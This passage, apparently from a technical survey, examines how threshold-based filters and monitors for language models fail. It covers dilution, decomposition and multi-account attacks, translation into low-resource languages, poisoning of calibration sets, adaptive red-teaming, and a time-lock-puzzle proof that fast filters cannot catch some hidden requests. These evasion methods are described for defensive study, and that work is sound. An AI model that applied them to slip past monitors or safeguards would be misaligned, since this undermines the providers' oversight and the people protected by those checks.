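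A legitimate user who sends 30 requests with an average score of 0.05 reaches a total of 1.5, higher than the attacker's 1.2. If the scores are all equal, the system cuts this user off at the 21st request. Any user whose average score is above zero will eventually exceed T, so a running total ends up measuring how much somebody uses the service.

The filter can avoid this by adding up only the last ten scores, or only the six highest. The attacker may respond by diluting the attack, for example by sending three filler requests that score 0.05 after each real one. The table gives the highest total each user reaches under each rule, and totals above 1.0 trigger abstention.

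| Rule | Six attack requests | The same six, diluted | Legitimate user, 30 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of all scores | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Last ten scores | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Six highest scores | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Only the last rule gets all three cases right, and it does so because the legitimate user's scores are all the same, whereas real scores vary. If a quarter of this user's requests scored 0.2 and the rest scored zero, the average would still be 0.05, but the six highest would add up to 1.2. A security researcher or a toxicologist could easily have such a record.

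Brown and colleagues tested both kinds of defence in the 2025 study. A defence that read a user's most recent prompts worked when half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but failed when the attacker added so many harmless prompts that the harmful ones were no longer among the most recent. Another defence kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller trained guard model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

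Dilution still weakened the new defence. With thresholds set to catch 90% of attacks, between 13% and 19% of its alarms were correct, depending on how heavily the attacker diluted the attacks. That is poor, but much better than scoring each prompt on its own, where the share of correct alarms fell from 16% under light dilution to almost zero as dilution increased.

### Reading the whole conversation

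A monitor that reads the conversation can notice how the requests fit together, rather than relying only on a sum of scores. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* proposes such a monitor and supplies a dataset of 4,634 tasks for testing it. Pramod and colleagues built part of their October 2026 benchmark from that dataset. They turned 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences of requests into full transcripts, using a language model to write the agent's actions and the replies from its tools.

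They also test whether a monitor flags harm at the right time. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes when it takes the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. The median window in the decomposition transcripts is ten messages long.

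The results below use Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor and allow it to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Attacks flagged at any time | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
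| Suspicious passages quoted from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

This monitor did better when it read the whole conversation, but it also did surprisingly well reading one message at a time, which is supposed to miss decomposition attacks. It scored the agent's actions instead of the user's requests, and in many transcripts the agent took a plainly harmful step well before the last one, so the decomposition was again imperfect.

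Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An early flag still stops the attack, so a provider that only wants to block misuse may care less about the last column than Pramod and colleagues do. The column matters more for honest users, because a monitor that flags preparation will also flag people who prepare the same way for legitimate reasons.

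Monitors also flagged transcripts in which no harm occurred because the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts but ended each copy with a refusal at the first harmful step. Most of the monitoring models they tried flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. A system that keeps totals per user would count these requests against users even though the agent had refused them.

All these figures are probably optimistic. One model wrote all the transcripts, and nobody adapted the attacks to the monitors. Choosing thresholds on separate data lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average. A false positive rate of 10% is also far above what a public service could tolerate.

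Long histories also take more computation to monitor and can make monitors less accurate. If a monitor rereads the whole conversation at every message, the total computation grows with the square of the conversation's length. For 100 messages of 100 tokens each, it reads 505,000 tokens in total, compared with 10,000 if it reads only the newest message each time. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested monitors on lengthened records of an agent making bank transfers. Beyond about 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated harmless records as more suspicious than malicious ones.

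### Several accounts and several providers

An attacker can start new conversations to defeat a monitor that reads one conversation at a time, and open more accounts to defeat one that follows a user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Attackers had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty targets, with software that divided the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

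The 2026 study, which has the same lead author as the biology study, reproduced this kind of attack using cybersecurity exercises. A weaker open model divided the work among copies of GPT-5.2, none of which saw the whole task. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but 37% to 40% of them this way. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught nearly every attack that split a task within a single conversation, but only 20% of those spread over several accounts.

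Their defence works across all users at once:

1. A standard monitor scores each request.
2. Software groups the request with similar ones from any account.
3. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a limit set on past data, a language model reads the suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse.

The program compares each request with a summary of each group instead of with every earlier conversation, which keeps the delay negligible for about 99% of traffic.

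In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new defence stopped 81% to 87% of attacks at false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, while the standard monitor stopped 75% at a rate of 2.7%. An attack counted as stopped if the monitor refused any part of it, so even the standard monitor had many chances to stop each attack. When the ratio was a hundred to one, the new defence stopped 66% at a false positive rate of 1.5%, compared with 55% for the standard monitor. The advantage is moderate, and attacks on a public service are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

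In an adaptive test of this defence, six people attacked successive versions of it for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked and a live view of its scores. They found that they could make related requests land in different groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response, but they say it still does not solve the problem, because an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the parts can complete some of the task. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack under different accounts.

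Step 3 applies a fixed threshold to a group of requests instead of a single request. An attacker can stay below it by sending fewer requests or less suspicious ones, but this limits how much help the attacker can get, whereas a threshold on single requests allows any number of harmless-looking parts.

Providers can also make new accounts harder to open. The 2025 study suggests stronger payment or identity checks, similar to those banks must run on their customers, and notes that switching between accounts may itself leave a detectable pattern. These measures reduce users' privacy. To link accounts, a provider has to store and compare the conversations of all its users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong, and identity checks take away their anonymity. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as a form of surveillance.

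In the attack that Jones and colleagues studied, the provider of the frontier model received a single ordinary programming request for each task, and the harmful step took place on an open model that the attacker could run in private. More surveillance by one provider would therefore not have stopped the attack. If an attack were split between two commercial providers, they could detect it only by sharing their users' conversations, and this would not cover a model on the attacker's own computer.

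## When inputs differ from the data the threshold was set on

Developers always choose a threshold using past data, whether it applies to one message, one answer or everything an account has sent. The fourth premise in the case for thresholds is that the inputs a model receives in use resemble that data. Statisticians have stated this premise as an exact condition under which a threshold has a mathematical guarantee.

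### What calibration guarantees

The simplest guarantee limits an input filter's false positive rate. For example, the calibration set might be 999 legitimate prompts, with t set at their tenth-highest score. If a new legitimate prompt comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000, ignoring ties. It exceeds t only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens 1% of the time.

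This reasoning underlies conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any score into a decision with a controlled error rate. The scores can follow any distribution and need not be good at detecting attacks. The methods require only that the old and new inputs be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Inputs drawn independently from one fixed source meet this requirement.

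A similar guarantee exists for systems that withhold doubtful answers. The usual method picks the largest candidate threshold t at which the error rate among accepted calibration answers stays within a target α. Because that rate could be low by chance, Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, instead require an upper confidence bound on the error rate to stay within α. The true error rate exceeds this bound only with a small probability γ. If no candidate meets the requirement, their method reports that the target is unattainable.

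They offer two bounds. When n answers pass and k of them are wrong, the simpler bound, named after Wassily Hoeffding, is

k/n + √( ln(1/γ) / (2n) )

Suppose 1,000 answers pass, 30 of them are wrong, and γ is 5%. The observed error rate is 3%, but the bound is 6.9%, so this t does not meet a target of 5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is about 4%, so the same t meets the target.

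Under their theorem, any threshold the method selects keeps the true error rate among accepted answers at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration set. To cover K candidates at once, the theorem sets γ to δ/K for each. Their printed algorithm uses the full δ for every candidate, which is less strict.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven models on two sets of questions. With a target error rate of 10% and the Clopper–Pearson bound, Llama 3.1 8B had an average error rate of 9.0% on both sets, answering 61% of the commonsense questions and 94% of the trivia questions. In each of 100 trials, they randomly split the same data into calibration and test questions. This met the exchangeability assumption by design, so the experiments could not test what happens when it fails.

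The assumption is common to this kind of method. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (November 2026) also relies on exchangeable or independent data. Phillips and colleagues, who tune their thresholds on held-out questions, explicitly claim no conformal guarantee under distribution shift.

### How an average hides the worst questions

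The guarantee applies to the error rate averaged over all accepted answers. Suppose 95% of accepted answers are to easy questions, with 2% errors, and 5% are to hard questions, with 62% errors. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 62% = 5%, which meets a 5% guarantee. If an attacker sends only the hard questions, 62% of the accepted answers are wrong, and the attacker doesn't need to alter the model's uncertainty.

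How far the error can rise depends on how much the mix changes. Let P(x) be the share of accepted answers that concern input x in the calibration data, Q(x) its share in use, and e(x) the chance that the answer is wrong. If no input becomes more than B times as common, so that Q(x) ≤ B · P(x) for every x, then

Σ Q(x) e(x) ≤ B · Σ P(x) e(x) ≤ B · α

and the error rate is at most B times the promised rate. This assumes that the model itself has not changed, so that e(x) stays the same.

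| Share of hard questions | Actual error | B | Limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 10% | 8% | 2 | 10% |
| 50% | 32% | 10 | 50% |
| 100% | 62% | 20 | 100% |

A developer might reasonably guess that no question will become more than twice as common among next month's honest users. But an attacker can send nothing except a question that accounted for one in a million accepted answers, which makes B a million and the limit useless. If nobody had asked the question before, P(x) is zero and no B is large enough.

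*ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of conformal thresholds for email, points out that the guarantee on false positives still holds under this kind of attack, but only because it never covered detection.

### Natural shift

Natural shift happens without anyone trying to defeat the threshold, for example when a service opens in a new country, its users start pasting in code, or a developer rewrites the instructions that precede each question. The old threshold may then block too many honest users or let through too many mistakes.

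Tehabsim and colleagues measured the first problem by setting thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. This error also inflated MTK's detection rate. On Llama 2, it caught 96.5% of attacks but flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts at the same threshold.

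Sometimes the change in inputs does little harm. *ConformalGuard* calibrated one of its email filters on the archive of the company Enron, aiming to flag 1% of legitimate messages. The filter flagged 2.1% of legitimate messages from another collection when it used scores from the older language model BERT, and 0.6% when it used scores from Claude.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a much larger failure in a guardrail for agents that relies on text similarity. With its calibrated threshold, the guardrail flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. When the request templates and document formats were new, it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's. Templates and formats changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. For the first model, raising the threshold had also cut the number of real cases caught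 from 11 out of 19 to 1.

Natural shift can also raise the error rate among accepted answers. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then made half the test questions hard. They allowed an error rate of 10% among accepted answers.

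| Model | Trials over budget, same mix | Trials over budget, more hard questions | With a threshold for each difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 11% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 15% | 11% |

The method was meant to exceed the budget in at most 5% of trials, so it fell somewhat short of that target even without a shift. Salem and colleagues sorted the questions by the same uncertainty score the threshold used, which might have exaggerated the effect. When they sorted by another model's score instead, a single threshold still exceeded the budget in 31% to 39% of trials.

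Setting a separate threshold for each group controls the error when the mix of groups changes, but each threshold limits only the average error within its group. An attacker can look for the worst questions in the easy group as well as in the hard one.

### Chosen shift

An attacker selects inputs because the threshold handles them badly, but the same change in inputs can also occur naturally. For example, a request may be in Bengali because the user speaks Bengali, or because an attacker translated it from English to get past a filter.

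In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data. This raised the rate at which the requests got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Developers of newer guard models report covering up to 119 languages, though much of the multilingual training data is machine-translated from English.

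The remaining gap depends on the guard model. On 100 simple harmful prompts in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025), the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 scored 98.99 in English and 75.78 in Bengali. If these are F1 scores, as the values suggest, it caught 98 prompts in English and 61 in Bengali. The 8-billion-parameter version dropped much less, to 95.29 in Bengali. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of guard models also did best in English, so a developer who tests only in English will overestimate the protection in other languages.

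New wording in the same language can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models' results on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 prompts written for the study. Every model did worse on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 percentage points. The public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones set their requests in a context that the guard model had to understand.

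In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a filter with a threshold of 0.25 caught all 60 attacks that resembled GCG and all 100 that used a simple encoding. It caught none of the 60 attacks from the DrAttack family, whose average score was 0.05. A threshold of 0.03 caught them all, and *Reflex-Guard* suggests using different thresholds for different attacks. But the filter would have to recognise the type of attack before it could choose the matching threshold. Otherwise the 0.03 threshold must apply to every prompt, and the filter would also catch honest users' prompts that score above it.

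A lower threshold may not be practical either. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors at a target false positive rate of 1%, froze them, and then changed the type of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On average, the detectors gave the missed attacks at most about a 1% probability of being attacks, so only a threshold close to zero would catch most of them. All three detectors did badly on documents with hidden instructions that changed the model's behavior but contained nothing harmful.

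These misses mattered in practice, because the detectors let through most of the injections that worked on two small Qwen models. The thresholds are imprecise, since 1% of the 399 harmless calibration prompts is only about four prompts. Most of the attacks came from published collections, so they test the detectors against unfamiliar attacks more than adaptive ones. In the one adaptive test Biswas ran, a program rewrote the injections without access to the detectors' internals, and the miss rate rose to nearly 100%.

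### Deciding where to abstain after seeing the inputs

A defender with a fixed rule can always make it stricter, but the model will then abstain on more inputs from honest users. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that a binary classifier cannot avoid this tradeoff by choosing more carefully where to abstain, provided that each addition to the abstention region contains both ordinary and manipulated inputs.

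Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop the assumption that new inputs resemble old ones. They first explain why a rule fixed in advance cannot guarantee a low error rate against arbitrary inputs. If the rule accepts even one input that the classifier gets wrong, an attacker can send that input repeatedly, and every answer will be wrong.

A program called Rejectron decides where to abstain only after seeing the test inputs. The learner first trains a classifier h on labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything about h then chooses a batch of test inputs, which the learner sees without labels. Rejectron searches for another classifier that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

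This works because the true labelling rule is one of the classifiers in the search. If h were wrong on many of the inputs still accepted, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the search would have continued. Abstentions on ordinary inputs stay rare because every classifier that triggers one agrees with h on nearly all the training data.

With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of ordinary inputs rejected plus the share of test inputs answered wrongly is at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible combination. When training and test inputs come from the same source, the corresponding bound is d/n. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1% and d/n is 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can avoid the increase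 from d/n to √(d/n).

The guarantee requires the correct label to depend only on the input, through an unchanging rule from a known class of limited complexity. It also requires the inputs to arrive in a batch. That may suit a daily review of uploaded images, which Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, but a chatbot has to answer each question before the rest of the day's questions arrive. The guarantee also sets no fixed limit on abstentions for the attacker's inputs, since it may be right to reject an entire batch that is unlike the training data.

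### Learning from a stream that contains attacks

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a batch. Inputs arrive one at a time, some from a fixed source and the rest from an attacker, who may insert any number. The learner answers or abstains without knowing where the input came from, and is then told the correct label. Its total error counts every wrong answer and every abstention on an input from the fixed source, but not abstentions on inserted inputs.

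If the learner knows the exact distribution of ordinary inputs, its total error over T rounds grows no faster than d² log T, however many inputs the attacker inserts. For a learner that doesn't know the distribution, Goel and colleagues proved only a weaker bound of √(T log T) for classes with d = 1, and a similar one for rectangles.

Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that even for d = 1, there is a class on which every learner that doesn't know the distribution has a total error of at least order √T. Ignoring constants, a learner would make about 14 errors over a million rounds if it knew the distribution and 1,000 if it didn't.

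The proof divides the rounds into about √T blocks. Ordinary inputs fill one block and the attacker's inputs fill the others, but all the blocks look alike to the learner. An abstention therefore has about a 1 in √T chance of falling on an ordinary input. The proof makes the chance of a mistake about the same when the learner answers, so either choice adds up to about √T errors over T rounds.

A thousand errors in a million rounds is only 0.1%, so abstention can work against inserted inputs even when the learner does not know the distribution. Edelman and Goel also give a method for separating points in a plane with a straight line, with total error of about T to the power 2/3. A calibration set gives only partial knowledge of the distribution, but the 2023 method requires exact facts about it. Estimating those facts from examples in the obvious way would take a number of examples that grows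 as T raised to a power proportional to d.

A threshold fixed in advance has none of these guarantees, because it uses neither the batch of new inputs nor the labels revealed after each round. The sequential learners recover because each label rules out some of the classifiers that could be correct. A fixed threshold treats every copy of a bad input the same way, so T copies produce T errors.

### A threshold that moves

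Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, apply learning from a stream to language models. For each question, their system draws a threshold at random from 1,000 candidates. After the user rates the answer, it shifts probability away from candidates that would have returned a wrong answer or abstained needlessly. Each rating gives information about every candidate that would have made the same decision.

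If the attacker can choose each question using the entire history but cannot see the current random draw, the excess over the target error rate, averaged over T questions, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proven limit on this excess is loose for short periods. With 30,000 questions and 95% confidence, it is still about 7.5 percentage points if the system answers everything.

Lee and colleagues had one model act as an attacker and send 15,000 questions to GPT-5.4. The target error rate was 20%. The attacker began with only hard questions, and the system responded by abstaining more. The attacker then mixed in easy questions on which the model was underconfident, but errors stayed below the target. The extra abstention would be a problem on a shared service, where one user's hard questions could cause the system to withhold answers from others.

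The guarantee also covers the whole stream rather than each kind of question. With 80% of questions from the harder of two collections and a target of 10%, the error rate reached 13.8% after 60,000 questions. The error rate on the harder collection stayed between about 16% and 21% whatever the mix, so a user who asked only that kind of question would have had an error rate well above the target.

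### Recalibrating

A developer can also reset a fixed threshold from time to time. Salem and colleagues tested this after changing their instructions to make the model reason step by step. With the old threshold, the error rate was 20.3%, above the limit of 10%. A new threshold reduced it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Wording the instructions more formally did not require a new threshold, so a developer has to measure the effect of a change instead of guessing from how large it looks.

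Choosing a new threshold works if the score still ranks inputs well. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoored models that measures how often the main model accepts words drafted by a smaller one. Normal acceptance rates differed between chat, mathematics, code and summaries, so no single threshold suited them all. But inputs that triggered the backdoor scored far outside the normal range in all four, so a separate threshold for each would be enough.

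Moving t does not help when the score ranks inputs wrongly. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) divide an abstaining classifier's shortfall into parts, including ranking errors and distribution shift. They show that rescaling a score rarely changes how it ranks inputs. The injections that Biswas's detectors scored near zero are ranking errors, so those detectors need a different score.

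Tehabsim and colleagues found both problems in the same detectors. Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought false positives closer to the target, but it also revealed families of attacks that the detectors mostly missed. Changing the reference examples a detector compares prompts with could improve detection of one family but worsen detection of others.

The best time to recalibrate depends on how fast inputs change, which the developer doesn't know in advance. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a monitor that signals when incoming attacks have changed enough to justify a new threshold. Such a monitor needs statistics designed for repeated checking, because an ordinary test with a 1% false alarm rate, run daily, has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A monitor also can't stop attacks that succeed before it has processed enough of them to detect the change.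 *ConformalGuard* notes that monitoring cannot restore the guarantee under arbitrary shift.

Each recalibration needs new labels. To certify an error rate of 10% with 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson bound requires at least 29 accepted answers, even if all of them are right. A target of 1% requires 299. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama to a new set of questions, they could certify nothing with 25 labelled examples. With 50, the model could answer 28% of questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%. Recalibrating an input filter instead requires prompts known to be legitimate, and live traffic can't be assumed legitimate because it contains unlabelled attacks.

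Users' ratings are easy to collect, but they exist only for answers the system returned. They can show that t is too loose. Deciding whether to loosen it requires someone to grade answers the system withheld. Ratings can also be wrong. Random mistakes mainly made Salem and colleagues' method more cautious. With 10% of labels flipped, the Qwen model's coverage fell from 85% to 9%, because most answers were right and a random flip usually marked a right answer as wrong.

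An attacker would choose which labels to flip. Suppose 1,000 returned answers include 50 wrong ones, and the attacker gets 30 of those marked as right. The measured error rate falls from 5% to 2%, and the developer may loosen the threshold. The moving threshold of Lee and colleagues has the same weakness, because it controls the error rate measured from the feedback.

For an input filter, the attacker can instead try to get unusual prompts into the calibration set. If the attacker supplies the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 calibration prompts, a target false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold t at about the highest score of any honest prompt, and the filter stops almost no prompts that resemble honest ones. Forcing more abstention this way is much harder, because doubling the false positive rate would require adding about 1,000 low-scoring prompts to 1,000 honest ones.

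Researchers have studied such attacks on conformal methods that return a set of possible answers. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) defines a set as reliable if an attacker who stays within a stated limit on tampering cannot add or remove even one answer. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) calculates how far an attacker could move the threshold by altering at most k calibration examples.

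The same approach would work for the input filter. A developer who expects at most ten planted prompts could put t just below the twenty highest scores instead of the ten highest. At least ten of those twenty would be legitimate, so planted prompts could not push t above the level that the 1% budget allows. But if nobody had tampered with the data, the filter would block about 2% of legitimate prompts, twice the budget. The protection also depends on the developer's estimate of k, which an attacker with many accounts may exceed.

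## What a fixed threshold can claim to cover

A developer who sets the threshold to withstand ten planted calibration prompts is assuming that no attacker will plant more than ten. Every claim of protection depends on a threat model, a set of assumptions like this one about the attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. A filter that is adequate under one threat model can be useless under another, so nobody can check a claim that doesn't state its threat model.

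| Threat model | Evidence the claim needs | Can a fixed threshold supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental bad inputs and honest mistakes | Error rate and coverage on a recent, labelled sample of the service's own traffic | Yes, on average, while the traffic stays similar |
| Attacks copied from published collections | Detection rate on attacks the developer did not use when choosing t, at a stated false positive rate | Yes, if the score separates those attacks from ordinary inputs |
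| Attackers who know the method but get no feedback | Detection rate on attacks tuned against a substitute filter | Sometimes, but an attack with a low score on one filter often passes the other |
| Attackers who learn whether each input passed | Success rate after a stated number of queries to the real filter | Only if something else limits the number of queries |
| Attackers with full knowledge | Success rate of the best attack that treats t as a hard limit, or a proof | It can lower the success rate, but strong tests have not shown it near zero |
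| Attacks spread over many requests | Success rate on whole tasks, split across conversations and accounts | No, if the score covers one request at a time |
| Attackers who want the system to abstain | Share of legitimate inputs blocked when an outsider can add text | No, and a stricter threshold makes the attack easier |

An attacker with full knowledge can do anything that a less informed one can, so a defence that withstands the fully informed attacker also withstands copied attacks, but a defence tested only on copied attacks may still fail against an attacker with full knowledge.

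Ordinary statistics apply only near the top of the table. If a threshold catches all 300 attacks drawn at random from one source, that is evidence that it misses at most about 1% of attacks from that source. The result doesn't limit the miss rate against an adaptive attacker, who doesn't draw attacks from that source.

### Wording a precise claim

"Our filter blocks jailbreaks" is a vague claim. Read strictly, a single successful jailbreak refutes it, and read loosely, no result could. A precise version might look like this, with invented figures:

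> On 1 October 2026, we set the filter to stop 0.5% of English customer-service messages. It stopped 940 of 1,000 attacks from a public collection that we had not used to set it. Testers who knew the scoring model and could send 500 queries per task got past the filter and obtained a harmful answer on 62 of 100 tasks. We did not test other languages or attacks split over several messages.

The second version is less flattering but more useful. A bank that expects only copied attacks might accept the threshold, while a public chatbot would need another defence. The date matters because attacks improve. For example, researchers have published faster suffix searches since GCG.

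The false positive rate is also uncertain if it was measured on a small sample. If the 0.5% came from five false alarms among 1,000 messages, the true rate could easily be 1%, and the filter would turn away twice as many honest users as expected.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* defines its threat model well. Boreiko and colleagues allow the attacker to send one message and receive one reply. The attacker may inspect the model but may not write the start of its reply, remove the developer's instructions or change the chat format. Every window of the prompt must pass a bigram filter with a perplexity threshold of 38,276, chosen to accept 99.9% of real text. They also report how much computation each attack used.

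Under these conditions, the strongest adapted attack succeeded on 63% of 300 harmful requests with Llama 2 7B, 96% with Llama 3.1 8B and 45% with Gemma 7B. The conditions also make clear that these figures do not apply to conversations of several turns.

The same study shows why a claim about coverage has to describe the traffic. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests and counted how many the filter rejected for their wording alone. It rejected 0.3% in English, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, but none in Korean or Chinese. These are not false positive rates, because the requests were harmful. But the filter measures only how common the pairs of tokens are, so it would probably reject harmless Finnish at a similar rate, and a service with mostly Finnish traffic could not rely on the 99.9% figure.

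Anyone making such a claim should also state who or what decided whether an attack had succeeded. On 2,000 replies labelled by hand, the judging model used for the main results missed 18% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. An early version of Llama Guard missed 52% and wrongly flagged 8%. If the true success rate were 50%, the measured rate would be 43% with the first judge and 28% with Llama Guard.

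Stating the false positive rate also shows how much a stricter filter would help. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the share of real text that passes from 99.9% to 95%, the strongest attack struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. That is a substantial reduction against an informed attacker, though they tested only 50 requests and one model. The stricter filter also rejects one legitimate text in twenty, which few public services could accept.

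### Does raising the attacker's cost count as security?

Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023 that threat models for language models should limit the attacker's computation. The limit on how much an attacker may change an image does not carry over to prompts, and a model's maximum input length is too high to restrict attackers. They allowed their attacker 513,000 model evaluations, the same number as the original GCG attack, and argued that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the number needed.

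They also called robustness against attackers with full knowledge an aspiration rather than a realistic standard. Commercial providers keep their models' parameters secret. Someone who has the parameters can retrain the model to undo its safety training, and then doesn't need to evade a filter.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power. They accept that security can depend on how much computation an attack requires, as it does in encryption, but only if the attack would require more than current technology can deliver. A defence that a cluster of rented processors can break in 24 hours does not meet their standard.

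Boreiko and colleagues found that a filter can add little to the computation an attack needs. They attacked Llama 2 7B with no filter, with their bigram filter, and with a windowed filter based on the model's own perplexity. The last column converts their figures into time on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible speed for one data-centre chip.

| Filter | Attack success | Median operations per attack | Approximate time |
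|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 6 minutes |
| Bigram perplexity | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 minutes |
| Language-model perplexity | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 39 minutes |

The attack cost more than four times as much against the language-model filter as against the bigram filter, but it succeeded just as often. Boreiko and colleagues think this gives a false sense of security, because a researcher with a small budget might run out of money before finding the attacks and conclude that the filter had stopped them.

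In encryption, by contrast, adding one bit to a secret key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user. With a 128-bit key, a machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A threshold has no comparable setting. The developer can increase the attacker's work by lowering t, but each reduction also blocks more honest users.

Whether a modest cost deters anyone depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. Suppose an attack costs F to find and c each time it is used, and each use is worth v to the attacker. Over N uses, the attack pays when

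v > c + F/N

If finding an attack costs $5,000 (F) and each use costs one cent (c), an attacker who can use it only once must gain more than $5,000 to profit, while one who can use it 100,000 times must gain just over six cents per use. Thresholds mostly raise F, so they deter one-off attackers much better than people who share or sell what they find.

A provider can also detect and interrupt a long search against its live system, such as the UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers, but it cannot see computation on an attacker's private machine. Requiring more work from attackers therefore counts as security against people who would not find the attack worthwhile, provided the claim states how much work is required, how often the attacker must repeat it and when somebody last measured it. It is a poor basis for claiming security against a determined attacker with money.

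### Harmful prompts that no fast filter can catch

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no score can remove the need for all these qualifications if the filter has to run much faster than the model. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send a message that nobody can read until they have done a set amount of computation.

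The puzzle consists of a number r and a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

which is what remains after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. (Here t counts squarings and is not the threshold.) Nobody knows a way to skip steps or share them among many processors without knowing p and q. The person who made the puzzle does know them and can first reduce the exponent 2ᵗ modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

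With r = 2, n = 55 and t = 10, squaring 2 ten times and keeping only the remainder modulo 55 each time gives 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can reduce 2¹⁰ modulo (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 to get 24, then compute 2²⁴ mod 55 directly, which also gives 16. Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long and far more squarings, so the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

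In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. A program that writes ordinary prompts uses random bits to choose between words. The attacker replaces those bits with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which also look random, so the result reads like any other prompt from that program. Ball and colleagues define a model that recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

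A filter that cannot spend the time to solve the puzzle cannot tell these prompts from ordinary ones. In the terms used for detectors of machine-written text,

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + ε

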